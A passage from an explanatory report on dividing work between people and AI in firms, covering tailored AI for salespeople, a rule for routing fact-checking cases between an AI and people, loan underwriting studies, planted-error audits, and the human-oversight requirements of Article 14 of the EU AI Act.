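The same design may not suit everyone. Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, ran a field experiment with the sales force of a multinational pharmaceutical firm. According to the University of Geneva's *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction*, they classified salespeople as adaptors or innovators. In psychology, "adaptor" usually means someone who prefers to improve on established methods, and "innovator" means someone who prefers to replace them. The researchers then adjusted work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to fit each style.

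The Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent* reports that salespeople performed better when the AI was tailored to their style. The 40 percent gain in the title refers to meetings, not completed sales. When the firm introduced AI without tailoring it, performance could be worse than with no AI. The researchers' interviews and observations suggest that the untailored system disrupted routines and left people unsure of their role, and that some barely used it.

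Because the experiment changed four things together, it cannot show which of them mattered. To copy it, a firm would have to assess every worker's style and run two sets of procedures and incentives. The result is still a reason to be cautious about averages, because a pilot with volunteers, who probably like the new way of working, could show a gain that turns into a loss when the whole sales force has to use the system.

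### Which cases to give to the AI

A firm can also reduce checking by deciding in advance who handles what. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for this and tests it on fact-checking.

The method needs an AI that gives each statement a probability *x* of being true. The probabilities have to be calibrated, which means that 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true really are true. If the AI decides alone, it chooses the likelier answer, so it is right with a probability of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Next, the firm shows people these probabilities for a sample of cases and records how often they decide correctly at each value of *x*. This accuracy is called *V*(*x*). The rule is then

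let the AI decide if max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*); otherwise give the case to a person

If the AI is 90% sure and people who see that figure are right only 85% of the time, leaving the decision to people lowers accuracy, so the AI should decide. The curve *V* also shows whether it is useful to give people the AI's estimate in the remaining cases. If people's accuracy is about the same across a range of *x*, the exact figure helps them little in that range.

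In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements while seeing GPT-4o's estimates of the probability that each was true. They could search the web and earned more money for accurate answers. When the AI's estimate was 50%, no better than a guess, participants were right 62% of the time. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

Three groups of statements illustrate the choice. The percentages show how often each decision-maker is right.

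| AI's average estimate that the statement is true | AI alone | Person alone | Person who sees the estimate | Best arrangement | Best if a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 61% | 73% | Automate | Share |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | 64% | Leave to the person | Leave to the person |
| 81% | 81% | 74% | 79% | Automate | Share |

With 100 statements in each group, the AI alone would get 214 right and people alone would get 199. People who saw the estimates would get 216. Giving the middle group to people and the rest to the AI would raise the total to 221 (76 + 64 + 81).

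In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants. The times below are averages over all statements, with those the AI decided counted as zero.

| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's exact estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People see one of three rough estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
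| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, and people improved on that almost entirely by handling the cases on which it was unsure. Showing them its estimate on those cases made no significant difference. All five results were within two percentage points of the method's predictions, although two of the differences were too large to be likely by chance.

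Participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's estimates but were overconfident in their own information. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. If such overconfidence is common, feedback on people's own accuracy may work better than reassurance about the AI. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which managers who were told how well they had made hiring decisions chose to delegate to an algorithm 50% of the time, up from 34%.

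The method has drawbacks that a two-month study could not measure. People who receive only the doubtful cases no longer see the easy ones they might have learned from, and *V* may fall as their skills fade. The firm also needs the right answers for a sample of all its cases, but a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It must also update the split regularly. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people should still take a substantial share of the statements, but overall accuracy would be hardly better than if the AI decided everything.

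Giving people the complicated cases can be the wrong way to divide the work, because a case that is complex for a person may not be uncertain for the algorithm. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had 6.8% fewer defaults. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans. According to an earlier version of the paper (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), the algorithm's advantage came mainly from complex loans and from those where the underwriter's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

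In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that loan officers at a lender to small businesses added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they gathered and used more soft information, meaning impressions and local knowledge that are hard to put into a database. The officers added less where their interests conflicted with the lender's.

A firm can also split a single decision between a manager and an algorithm. In Flicker's method, summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue*, managers forecast demand, and an algorithm corrects the forecast for bias and calculates the order from it. In eight experiments this did better than both the managers' own orders and purely algorithmic ones. The planner with the Advent calendars would contribute what she knows about demand, and the formula would adjust the order for costs, a step people get wrong.

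### Planted errors and random audits

None of these arrangements shows a firm how many errors its staff miss. The firm can find out by planting errors for them to catch, as airport security does by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

Suppose a firm plants 100 wrong invoices over two weeks, and the clerk catches 60 of them along with 60 real errors. If she is equally good at catching both, there were about 100 real errors (60 / 0.6), and she missed about 40. The estimate is rough, because catching 60 of 100 is consistent with a true detection rate between about 50% and 70%, which would mean between about 85 and 120 real errors. Without the planted invoices, the firm would know only about the 60 real errors she reported.

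Planted errors may also help people spot real ones, as extra targets did in the letter-search experiments by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues. But those sessions were short, so the benefit may not last for an invoice clerk who does the job for years. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that alertness may fade soon after a visible failure, but it is too small to show how often a firm should plant errors.

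*Humans in the Loop* recommends that employers introduce random errors or tests and reward staff for vigilance, but it does not test these measures. The drawbacks include the time spent on fake cases and the risk that somebody makes a payment on one. Staff who feel tricked may also start looking for the fakes, which are easy to recognise if they all look alike.

A firm can plant only the errors it can think of. Nobody at AccComp would have planted a report without depreciation differences, because the accountants had forgotten that the differences existed. Random audits can catch such errors if the auditor works from independent evidence, such as the tax rules or the supplier's own records. But when errors are rare, audits find few of them. If three wrong invoices a day get past the clerk and an auditor rechecks a random 100 of the 2,000, the chance of finding at least one is

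1 − 0.95³ = 14%

At three minutes per invoice, this takes five hours a day. Over 20 working days, the auditor would find about three of the 60 missed errors. That is enough to estimate roughly how many errors get through, but most of them would still go uncaught.

When the records lack an outcome, auditors have to run a trial to observe it. The shop whose AI keeps ordering fewer salads could order 80 on a few randomly chosen days. Since demand is never above 80, sales on those days would show the true demand, though about 20 salads would be wasted each time. A lender could likewise approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise reject, but this would be much more expensive because some of the loans would go bad.

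### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems for recruiting staff and judging whether individuals can repay a loan, but generally not software that sets prices or orders stock. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also supply the system so that overseers can do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

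| What overseers must be able to do | Related evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect malfunctions | Only 18 of 48 people in the heart-sound experiment said that the AI had changed, even when asked |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Most participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, but many still adopted its error |
| Interpret the output correctly | Loan evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons chose their overrides better |
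| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Managers' overrides helped on some products and did harm on others |
| Intervene or stop the system | Taobao workers could step in at any time, but often did so after the customer was already frustrated |

None of these experiments tested compliance with Article 14, but they show that people who have the power to intervene do not always use it well. The article requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it does not set a minimum level of error detection or require anyone to measure it.

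*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, describes this awareness requirement as hard to enforce and argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether a recruiter has one minute or ten for each application.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts or medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private firm that installs a hiring system in November 2027 and does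 not significantly change its design may therefore never have to comply.

Technical standards could turn the law's general wording into specific tests, and a provider that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026, however, only one official standard for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. That standard covers quality management, and the others are still in development.
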